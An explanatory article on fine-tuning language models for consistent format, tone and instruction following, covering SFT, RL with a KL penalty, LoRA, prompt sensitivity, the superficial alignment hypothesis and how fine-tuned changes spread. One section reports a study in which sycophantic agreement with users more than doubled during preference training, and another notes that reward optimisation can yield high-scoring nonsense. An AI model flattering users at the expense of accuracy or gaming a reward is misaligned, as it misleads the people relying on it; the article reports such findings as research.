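# Fine-tuning language models for stable format, tone and instruction-following, and how the changes spread

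## What fine-tuning changes and when behaviour counts as unstable

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights, often many billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights using new example texts or scores for the model's own output.

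Developers sometimes fine-tune a model to add a skill, but often the model already has the skill and applies it inconsistently. For example, it may return the requested data format on most requests but not all, or keep a formal tone for three turns and then lose it. Fine-tuning can make such behaviour more consistent. It can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change, because the same weights produce every reply.

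### From text prediction to an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the network over a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and adjust the weights to make the token that actually comes next more probable. The resulting base model continues text but does not dependably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training (all training after pretraining), gives the example of a prompt that asks for France's capital. A base model might add the same question about Germany, extending what looks like a list of questions, while a tuned model answers that the capital is Paris. Tuning changed which continuation is likely, and need not have taught the model anything about Paris. Researchers dispute how widely this account applies and whether tuning mainly teaches style.

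A conversation with an assistant is one long text that the model continues. Special markers separate the user's messages, the assistant's replies, and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Changing the system prompt changes the model's input but not its weights.

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives the quantities for a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The model's main pretraining run used 6 trillion tokens. Post-training for the version that reasons before answering used about 2.3 million worked examples, 200,000 pairs of better and worse responses, and 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts.

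### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works from example responses. Each training item pairs a prompt *x* with a response *y* that a person or another model wrote, and the weights move so as to make *y* more probable after *x*. Training minimises the loss, which is minus the log probability of the response given the prompt:

$$L = -\log P(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

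Here $y_t$ is the *t*-th token of the response and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. A token the model already gives a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the loss, while one it gives 0.05 adds 3.0, so the largest corrections come where the model would have written something else. Lambert explains that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to reply rather than to imitate users. Developers also use a lower learning rate, which sets the step size, than in pretraining. For OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family, the peak rate was thirty times lower in SFT.

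The loss weights every token of the response equally, so training can have side effects. Suppose a developer collects a thousand replies because they contain valid JSON, a standard text format for structured data, and they all happen to open with a cheerful greeting. Training on them raises the probability of the greeting as well as of valid JSON.

### Reinforcement learning and KL divergence

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes the responses itself, and each one receives a score, or reward. The reward may come from a program that runs a simple check, such as whether a maths answer is right, or from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Text sampled from the model being trained is called on-policy data.

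*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps. OpenAI first used SFT on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations from hired labellers, then trained a reward model on the labellers' rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, and finally used RL against that reward model on 31,000 prompts.

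A reward is only a stand-in for what developers want, and a model pushed hard enough towards it can end up producing high-scoring nonsense. The usual guard is a penalty on moving away from the model as it stood before RL. Training then maximises

$$E\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where *r* is the reward, *E* an average over prompts and sampled responses, π the probabilities that each model assigns to responses, and β the price of a given amount of drift. The drift itself is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

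$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the tuned model, of the log of how many times more probable each response is under the tuned model than under the original. If the original opens half its replies with a greeting and the tuned model opens nine in ten that way, the divergence for that feature alone is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Identical models have a divergence of zero. Swapping the two models in this example gives 0.51, so the divergence is not a true distance. It grows very large when the tuned model often produces text that the original almost never would.

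Lambert reports that most implementations of RL from human feedback still used the penalty in 2026. Olmo 3's RL stage does not use it. Olmo 3 also has a stage of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. DPO trains directly on pairs of responses, making the better response more probable relative to the worse one.

### LoRA

All these methods can update every weight or only a small addition. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes an original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

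$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W_0$ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*. The rank *r* is much smaller than *d* or *k*, and α is a constant that scales the addition. With a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the developer trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *B* starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original before the first training step. Subtracting the addition after training restores the original.

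LoRA can change behaviour outside the trained task even though it freezes the old weights $W_0$, because the matrices it adds take part in the computation for every prompt. These matrices can matter even when they are small. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction data, and in RL on maths problems did so even at rank 1. It fell behind once the data exceeded what the added matrices could store.

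### A test for unstable behaviour

Behaviour is unstable when a model can produce it but does not do so reliably across wordings, contexts, turns or repeated samples. Repeating the same prompt can be enough to reveal instability, because each token is usually drawn at random according to the model's probabilities, so the reply can differ each time.

Running the same task many times, in several wordings, and counting the successes helps separate instability from missing knowledge. A model that returns valid output in 93 of 100 samples can do the task, and training can make valid output more frequent. A model that fails all 100 times lacks a fact, a skill or information that the prompt should have supplied.

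Even if a model fails a hundred times in a row, its true success rate could be as high as about 3%, and a different wording might raise that rate, so testing one prompt is not enough. Success must also be hard to reach by luck, since a model that gets 25% on four-option questions may be guessing.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reported that training had brought a version of GPT-4o to 93% on the company's own test of complex JSON schemas, which prescribe the fields and types of value that the output must have. OpenAI judged this too unreliable for robust applications. At that rate, a program that calls the model ten times in a row and needs valid output each time would succeed only about 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰). At 99% per call, it would succeed about 90% of the time. These estimates assume that failures are independent. If failures are concentrated in a few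 difficult schemas, most such programs will succeed and a few will fail every time.

### How much trivial wording matters

The wording part of the problem is usually called prompt sensitivity. Minor or seemingly irrelevant edits to a prompt can change a model's output a great deal (*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, 2025). The best-known measurement is in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which varied only separators, capital letters, spacing and numbering style across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random layouts per task, the median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points. The widest gap was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and instruction tuning, and a layout that suited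 one model often did poorly with another.

Those models are old, and some of the measured sensitivity may come from how the answers were scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates, and traced much of the reported sensitivity to two scoring methods. The first compares the probabilities of fixed answers. The second requires an exact string, so it fails correct answers that are worded differently. Sclar and colleagues used the first method for their main results and a version of the second for supplementary results, so the 2023 numbers probably overstate how unstable the models were.

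The objection is weaker where the format is itself the task. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested 46 models on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as a minimum word count. They generated nine variants of each prompt: three rephrasings, three with an extra harmless requirement, and three with the requirement or the task slightly altered. A model got credit only if it satisfied all ten versions. GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46, scored 95.9% on the original prompts but 78.4% on this stricter measure. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

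Rephrasing explains only part of GPT-5's drop. It satisfied all four prompts in 90.4% of cases when they were the original and its three rephrasings, and in 86.5% when they were the original and the three versions with an extra requirement. Its failures also tend to fall in the same cases: it passed all ten prompts 78.4% of the time, compared with the roughly 66% expected if each prompt were an independent trial with a 95.9% chance of success. Average accuracy is a poor guide to consistency across prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the open models on the original prompts but 7th when all ten had to pass.

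*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, found that the interaction between phrasing and example accounted for an average of 54% of the variability on individual examples across four models. The same phrasing can work for one question and fail for the next, and hardly any phrasing is best for every question.

### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is a better prompt, with clearer instructions or a worked example. It needs no training and is easy to undo. But Sadrieh's result suggests that prompting has limits, since a phrasing that helps with one input may make another worse, and the search for a good prompt starts again with each new task. A developer who has an automatic checker can also sample several replies and keep one that passes. Dong and colleagues found this the most effective of the fixes they tried. It lifted Qwen3-4B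 above Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest open model in their comparison, but it requires extra computing on every request.

In constrained decoding, software determines after each token which tokens could legally come next and sets the probability of all others to zero. OpenAI's version converts the developer's schema into a formal grammar that defines which tokens are legal. For instance, an opening brace is legal at the start of a JSON object but not halfway through a field name. With constrained decoding, GPT-4o went from 93% to 100% on the same test. The guarantee covers only the shape of the output. A field can still hold the wrong number, the model can still refuse, and a length limit can cut the reply short. The method also can't enforce a requirement that no grammar can express, such as sounding patient.

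The remaining option is to update the weights, so that the behaviour needs no reminder in the prompt. Training can change tone and judgement as well as form. It can also reduce prompt sensitivity, but this depends on the training method. When Sadrieh trained models on several phrasings of each instruction, at least two phrasings pushed 57% of the trainable parameters in opposite directions. Two methods that resolve those conflicts nearly halved the variance on individual examples in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. The other training methods in the comparison, including mixing in more phrasings, raised accuracy without reliably reducing that variance.

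### Where a trained change can spread

A prompt affects only the conversation that contains it, and a grammar affects only the output it filters, but fine-tuning changes the weights the model uses for every input. The fine-tuning data cover a limited range of inputs, contexts and outputs, called the training distribution. Generalisation is the effect of training beyond that range. A trained change can spread in four directions: to new inputs, to new contexts, to other behaviours and to abilities the model had before fine-tuning. The same training run may do well in one direction and badly in another.

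New inputs are further requests of the kind the model was trained on. Developers usually want the change to spread to them, but it does not always do so. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned to navigate city streets using directions such as north and east, and was then tested on a version that used left and right. Before training, it got 80.8% of steps correct in the second version. RL raised this to 91.8%, while SFT cut it to 1.3%.

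A new context is a different setting around the request, such as another system prompt or a later turn in the conversation. A company might train a playful tone under one system prompt and want it nowhere else. If every training example includes that system prompt, a model that uses the tone everywhere fits the data as well as one that uses it only with that prompt. The tone may then appear in the default persona, the character a model shows when no system prompt specifies another.

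Training can also change behaviours that the data did not target. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy, through the training stages of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model. The rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled in the DPO stage and remained elevated through RL. For 125,000 of the pairs in that DPO stage, the developers used a response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as the preferred one and a response from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, as the rejected one. They did not choose the preferred responses for agreeing with the user, but training on these pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged.

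Earlier abilities are those the model had before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can weaken them, which researchers call forgetting. InstructGPT's scores on public language benchmarks fell during RL, so OpenAI mixed pretraining text back into the training to restore them.

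## Instruction following from a thousand examples or fewer

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations before adding rankings and RL. A year later, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that 1,000 examples and no RL could produce a usable assistant. The team fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on prompts that varied widely and responses that shared the style of a helpful assistant. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and the team wrote most of the rest.

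Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. LIMA also tended to beat the same base model tuned on 52,000 machine-generated examples. GPT-4 and DaVinci003 are long out of date, but the last comparison holds the base model fixed, so it is still useful evidence about the data. In further tests on a smaller LLaMA, with ChatGPT grading helpfulness from 1 to 6, training on up to sixteen times as many examples from one source brought no improvement. Filtering that source for quality and style added half a point.

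LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no conversations. The model could still hold one, but in six of ten test chats it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. Adding 30 dialogues to the training set cut the failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. In another small test, adding six examples with a prescribed structure made the model more consistent on requests such as a marketing plan with named sections.

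Zhou and colleagues interpreted the results with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, their word for the training that produces an assistant, teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

A thousand examples did not make the assistant dependable. Six of the 50 answers that the team checked by hand did not meet the request, and Zhou and colleagues warned that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak response. The evidence for the hypothesis was also indirect, because a small training set could in principle change the model substantially.

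### How many tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured the change directly. They had a tuned model, Llama-2-chat, answer 1,000 queries, taking its most probable token at each step. At every position, they gave the untuned Llama-2 the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the tuned model's token. The untuned model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time.

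The two models differed most on tokens that mainly concerned style or safety, such as "However", "Thank", "sorry" and "Remember". They mostly agreed on factual content. The differences were greatest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on. Given the opening words "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could often complete the answer.

This suggested that a prompt might replace tuning. Lin and colleagues put a system prompt and three carefully styled example answers before each query, without changing the model's weights. On their own test set, Mistral-7B with this prompt matched or beat the version its developers had fine-tuned.

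The percentages make tuning look smaller than it is. The base model always saw text that the tuned model had written, so it never had to recover from a bad opening of its own. If 22% of tokens differ, a 100-token answer contains about 22 tokens where the base model would have chosen a different one. A low count also doesn't mean that the changes are simple. A weak chess engine may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but the other 5% can still be very hard to work out. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), who make this analogy in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, set out to see how simple the change could be.

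### Training on responses alone

Ordinary instruction tuning is SFT on instruction-response pairs. Hewitt and colleagues kept LIMA's responses but replaced every instruction with an empty string. A model trained this way can learn what an assistant's replies look like, but the data contain almost no information about which reply belongs to which request.

They tried this on Llama-2-7B and on an early OLMo model whose developers had not intentionally put instruction data into pretraining. A language model compared each reply with one from the same base model tuned in the ordinary way, with a correction for length. Equal quality would give a win rate of 50%. The response-only models won 43.3% and 43.7% of comparisons, while the untuned models won 2.4% and 4.7%.

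Hewitt and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. The words "user" and "assistant" in the markers around the text might have hinted at the task, but Llama-2-7B still had a win rate of 41.8% with the neutral labels A and B. Some responses also began by restating the question. After the team rewrote those 99 responses, the OLMo model still had a win rate of 43.3%.

It seems that the base models already link requests to suitable replies. To check, Hewitt and colleagues paired up instructions at random and asked whether a model gave the right response a higher probability than the response to the other instruction:

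$$P(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction}) > P(\text{response}' \mid \text{instruction})$$

Untuned Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than after ordinary tuning (77.4%). A base model can pass this test and still not answer, because it may give other text, such as another question, a higher probability than either response. Training that makes assistant-like replies more probable in general can then make the right reply the most probable output.

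*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) independently found the same effect in four newer models and with three datasets. Human raters accepted 90% of the replies from response-only versions of Gemma-2-9B. When raters compared response-only and ordinary versions of Llama-3.1-8B, they called 72% to 82% of pairs a tie, depending on the dataset. In the remaining pairs, they preferred the ordinary version about three times as often as the response-only one.

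Part of that gap came from format. An and colleagues examined the cases where the ordinary version won and found that it had often chosen a layout better suited to the request. So response-only training teaches a range of formats, and the paired instructions help the model choose among them. Response-only models also learned when to refuse. After training on refusals that named the policy behind them, with no harmful requests in the data, they refused harmful requests nearly as often as models trained on the pairs.

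### Training on a single task

If the model only needs to learn what good replies look like, training on replies of the wrong kind should fail. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with five narrow datasets, each pairing one kind of request with one kind of output. The table gives win rates against the same ordinary tuned models as before.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
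| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses, no instructions | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Maths word problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Every dataset except chess produced a model that followed general instructions to some degree, though clearly less well than a model with ordinary tuning. These models did not simply repeat their training task. In a blog post also titled *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt reports that the model tuned on maths mostly writes a normal-looking recipe when asked for tiramisu.

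The ranking test suggests why. Before fine-tuning, the base model already assigns a much higher probability to a recipe than to a page of arithmetic as the reply to a recipe request. Training on maths problems makes the model more likely to answer at all, and to use a particular notation after maths problems. No example trains it to answer a recipe request with arithmetic, so the original ranking mostly survives. This explanation is an inference, since nobody traced the mechanism inside the model.

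The team checked how far the maths style spread by comparing each test instruction with the training problems and each reply with the training answers. On requests that closely resembled the maths problems, the model used the full maths style. On most others, the only trace of that style was that the reply ended with four hash signs and a number, as every answer in the maths dataset does. A model tuned on recipes likewise began its answer to a history question with a hyphen, as its training recipes do. The content adapted to the request, but a small, constant feature of the training format appeared where it wasn't wanted.

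The chess-tuned models, by contrast, answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues speculate that this is partly because most games start with one of very few moves. If the first few tokens hardly vary, a model can learn to produce them whatever the request, and after "1. e4" a chess game is the natural continuation. Developers who train on examples with identical openings may run into a milder form of this problem.

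### An adapter with three rules

So many kinds of training produced instruction following that Hewitt and colleagues suspected the required change was simple. To find out, they wrote one by hand. Their adapter does not touch the weights. It multiplies the base model's probability for each possible next token *w*, given the text so far *x*, by a second probability that comes from rules:

$$P_{\text{adapted}}(w \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\;P_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad P_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x) \propto e^{\,r(w,x)}$$

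Here *r* is the sum of the scores that the rules assign to the token, and *Z* rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A score of zero leaves a token's relative probability unchanged, while a score of −5 divides it by about 150.

1. The token that ends the reply gains score steadily, at 15*i*/250 after *i* tokens. At 50 tokens this multiplies its relative probability by about 20, and at 200 tokens by more than 160,000. Base models otherwise tend to run on.
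2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed score everywhere. Pieces of the formatting markers get −4, "I" gets −5 and "should" gets −6, while bullet points, headings, line breaks and exclamation marks get +1. Untuned models often repeat the markers or drift into phrases such as "I don't know".
3. Every token already used gets −1.5, which cuts its relative probability to about a fifth. Hewitt found that base models often wrote a reasonable first sentence and then kept producing variations on it.

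None of these rules contains information about what a particular instruction requires. Yet Llama-2-7B with the adapter won 24.4% of comparisons against the ordinary tuned model, about the same share as the maths-tuned version. Its win rate fell to 10.4% without the first rule, 16.3% without the second and 14.3% without the third.

The team chose the rules and scores by hand, using a separate set of 56 instructions. Many of the answers are coherent but not very good. Hewitt also doubts that fine-tuning on a single task teaches a model these particular rules. Still, the adapter shows that a simple change can be enough to make a model follow instructions. If several simple changes work, it is less surprising that training on poems or maths produces one of them.

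Hewitt and colleagues find it encouraging that models generalise far beyond the fine-tuning data, falling back on sensible behaviour that pretraining made available. They add that changing a model's behaviour on all inputs may be surprisingly hard, because outside the trained range it tends to return to following instructions in the usual way. A developer who wants a tone or format everywhere may need examples from more than one kind of request. The team also advises developers who release a model tuned for one task to test it as they would a general chatbot, since users can get it to act as one.

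### Style settles before reasoning does

Nearly all these results depend on a person or model picking the better of two replies, a method that can reward style over correctness. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems and the maths copy 46.5%, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA copy's replies in 84.4% of cases and the maths copy's in 0.24%.

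They then tuned models from three families on growing amounts of data for maths, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Scores kept rising with the number of examples *D*, roughly as a power law:

$$\text{score} \propto D^{1/b}$$

The constant *b* depends on the model and the task. If *b* were 5, for instance, each doubling of the data would multiply the score by about 1.15. The improvement is slow, but it does not level off after a thousand examples.

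To see what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors fell quickly and levelled off at about 100 training examples. Errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full training set, which was 7,500 problems for maths. The researchers concluded that the superficial alignment hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

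A hundred examples may be enough for a developer who only wants a steadier format, at least if the format is familiar. But the results are a serious problem for the claim that a small dataset can provide all the fine-tuning a model needs. The extra maths training may have taught new skills or made existing ones more reliable, and benchmark scores could rise in either case. Raghavendra and colleagues allow that models may be learning to apply reasoning more effectively.

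### Measuring a change by the length of a program

Part of the dispute comes from the hypothesis itself, which never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace those words with a quantity. A task *T* consists of a range of inputs, the probability of meeting each one, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at score δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program whose average score reaches δ:

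$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P}\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

The shortest program that scores 90% on school maths problems would presumably be very long, since it has to handle ordinary English as well as arithmetic. Conditional complexity, written $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score when it can also use a model's weights θ, which don't count towards its length. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that many useful tasks have high complexity without a pretrained model and low complexity with one.

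No procedure can compute these minimum lengths in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built actual programs and measured them. Each program they find sets an upper limit, because a shorter one may exist. They used three ways to adapt a model:

- Put a few examples in the prompt. The program stores the prompt in compressed form.
- Fine-tune on a selection of examples. The program stores the examples and repeats the training when it runs.
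- Add trained LoRA matrices. The program stores the matrices.

For the dataset and the prompt, the model itself compresses the text. An example needs fewer bits the more probability the model assigns it. Its length is the minus log probability that SFT uses as its loss, expressed in bits. Measuring in bits puts LIMA's small dataset, Lin's three-example prompt and LoRA's small matrices on a common scale.

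Without adaptation, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%.

Reaching a base model's best attainable score sometimes took a much longer program. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model needed about 0.6 megabytes for maths and 3 megabytes for IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions. The maths score of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, did not level off until the program was about 6.2 gigabytes long, roughly the size of the model itself.

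Post-training made these lengths much shorter. With the post-trained versions of the two smaller models, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference to the score. Scores also rose, with SmolLM3's best maths result going from 58.4% to 82.8%. One reason may be that the developers of both models had included training data for these two benchmarks in post-training, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the results give a concrete meaning to the idea that post-training brings out abilities learned in pretraining. The models could already perform well before post-training, but only with a long program.

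The definition addresses Raghavendra and colleagues' point by specifying a target score. A few hundred bytes can give a model most of its improvement on maths, but the last few points require much more data, so small datasets can work well and larger ones can still help. The definition also settles whether examples, parameters or prompts are the right evidence, since all three are ways to find short programs.

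It does not set a threshold for how short the program must be or how high it must score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to choose these thresholds, so they report the whole trade-off between length and score. They also cannot estimate how long a program would have to be without a pretrained model, so the claim that these tasks are complex without one is plausible but not measured. Program length also does not measure side effects, since a short program can change a model's replies on every input, as the three-rule adapter does.

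### Maths gains from 26 bytes

Reasoning was the strongest case against the hypothesis, and RL can improve reasoning with even smaller changes. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) cut a version of LoRA down to 13 trainable numbers, or 26 bytes. Fixed random matrices spread the effect of those numbers across the network. Training them with RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while training the same 13 numbers with SFT raised it to 83%.

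They attribute this to how much information the model has to store under each method. In SFT, it has to store every detail of a worked solution, relevant or not. In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, each attempt provides at most one bit of useful signal, and details unrelated to the reward tend to cancel out over many attempts.

The model in this experiment had already been through post-training, so the result shows how little more it needed and is weaker evidence about base models. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Another comparison in the same paper uses a GSM8K score from earlier work, 88.2%, for the model before this training, so it is unclear how much of the 15-point gain came from better reasoning and how much from fitting the test's expected answer format. The gains do extend to harder problems. The average score across six maths benchmarks rose from 40.3%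 to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion.

### Where in the network the changes occur

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Mistral models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, layer by layer. In the largest model, a measure of similarity between the two versions' internal representations stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the final layer. Similarly, in the 13-billion-parameter model, the weights of the last layer changed about twice as much as those of the early layers.

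The layers near the output change most, which fits Lin's finding that tuning mostly alters which words the model picks, but training only those layers worked poorly. Zhao and colleagues divided the network into five blocks and put LoRA matrices in only some of them, keeping the number of trained parameters about the same. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, training a single inner block gave 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% when the matrices covered every layer. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the block nearest the output gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also got poor maths scores from training only the output layer. Improving at maths therefore seems to take more than changing the final choice of words.

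Zhao and colleagues go further and argue that the middle layers absorb new information while the last layers overwrite old information. Their direct test of this is weak. They swapped blocks of layers between the base and tuned versions, but in the example they report, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by only 0.001 to 0.003. The study also covers only SFT on models that use all their weights for every token, so it is uncertain whether RL or other designs would show the same pattern.

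## Teaching style compared with teaching facts

Developers often hear that fine-tuning suits behaviour and not knowledge, so they should train for tone and format and put facts in the prompt. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, illustrate this advice with two experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the first, they rewrote ordinary chats in ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic and melancholic, and fine-tuned a separate model on each. Another model then matched ten replies to the ten tones with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for random matching. In the second, they fine-tuned on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sporting events in 2024, which took place after the model's original training data ended. The tuned models answered only 11% of questions about those events correctly.

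The two experiments differ in more than whether they teach style or facts, as Zhao and his co-authors argue. The experiments also don't show whether trying to teach facts does any harm. The usual worry is that it causes hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact.

### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They asked it short factual questions, such as where a place is. They asked each question ten times, each time after a different set of four worked examples. For each set they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question.

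| Category | Most probable answer | Random samples | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Correct with all ten sets | Not needed | 24% |
| Maybe known | Correct with some sets | Not needed | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% |

The middle two categories are unstable behaviour applied to facts.

The team then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with varying shares of unknown facts. It learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the data), when the model had fitted most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the training data made almost no difference to accuracy.

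After 50 epochs the model had fitted everything, and the unknown examples did real damage. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly at its early peak but 55.8% at the end. The test questions did not overlap with the training data, so the model was getting wrong what it had previously got right. Across all the mixtures and epochs, a simple formula described the accuracy well:

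$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here *N* is the size of the training set, and the other two counts are the known and unknown examples that the model has fitted so far. If half the set is known and half unknown, the formula gives a score of about 40.6% for a model that has fitted only the known half, and 36.4% once it has fitted the unknown half too. The same pattern appeared, with smaller coefficients, on seven kinds of question absent from training, so more errors about who founded a company can accompany learning unknown locations.

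Training on "maybe known" examples worked best, giving 43.6% accuracy overall, compared with 40.5% for highly known examples. Most of the gain came on other "maybe known" questions (69.9% against 60.1%). Fine-tuning made the model more reliable at recalling facts it could previously recall only some of the time. That is more than a change of style, so it counts against the strictest reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis.

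Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed at 61.8% however long training ran. But the model answered only 58.7% of questions at the early peak, so it gave correct answers to about 36% of the whole test, compared with 43% for the model that always answered. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

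### Copied length and borrowed phrases

Gekhman's study covers one model, full fine-tuning and one-line answers. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) covers longer replies and compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, mainly on Llama 2 models. With GPT-4 as judge, LoRA on 1,000 general examples produced more factual and useful answers than full fine-tuning on 326,000. It even did better on medical questions than full fine-tuning on 52,000 medical examples.

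In one comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model, LoRA mostly changed how sentences opened, while full fine-tuning also changed what followed. With LoRA, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.48 over the first 5% of each sentence and 0.13 over the rest. With full fine-tuning, it was 1.08 and 0.59.

Some of the errors came from imitating the length and detail of the training answers. LIMA's 1,000 responses are long and detailed, and a model fully fine-tuned on them wrote long answers even on subjects where it had learned little. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten those responses and trained a second model on the short versions. Four human experts then compared the two models' answers. In 32.5% of cases, only the first model invented facts while drawing out its answer. In another 18%, only the first model got the core facts wrong. The long style was a clear advantage in only 11.5%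 of cases, where both answers were accurate and the longer one gave more detail.

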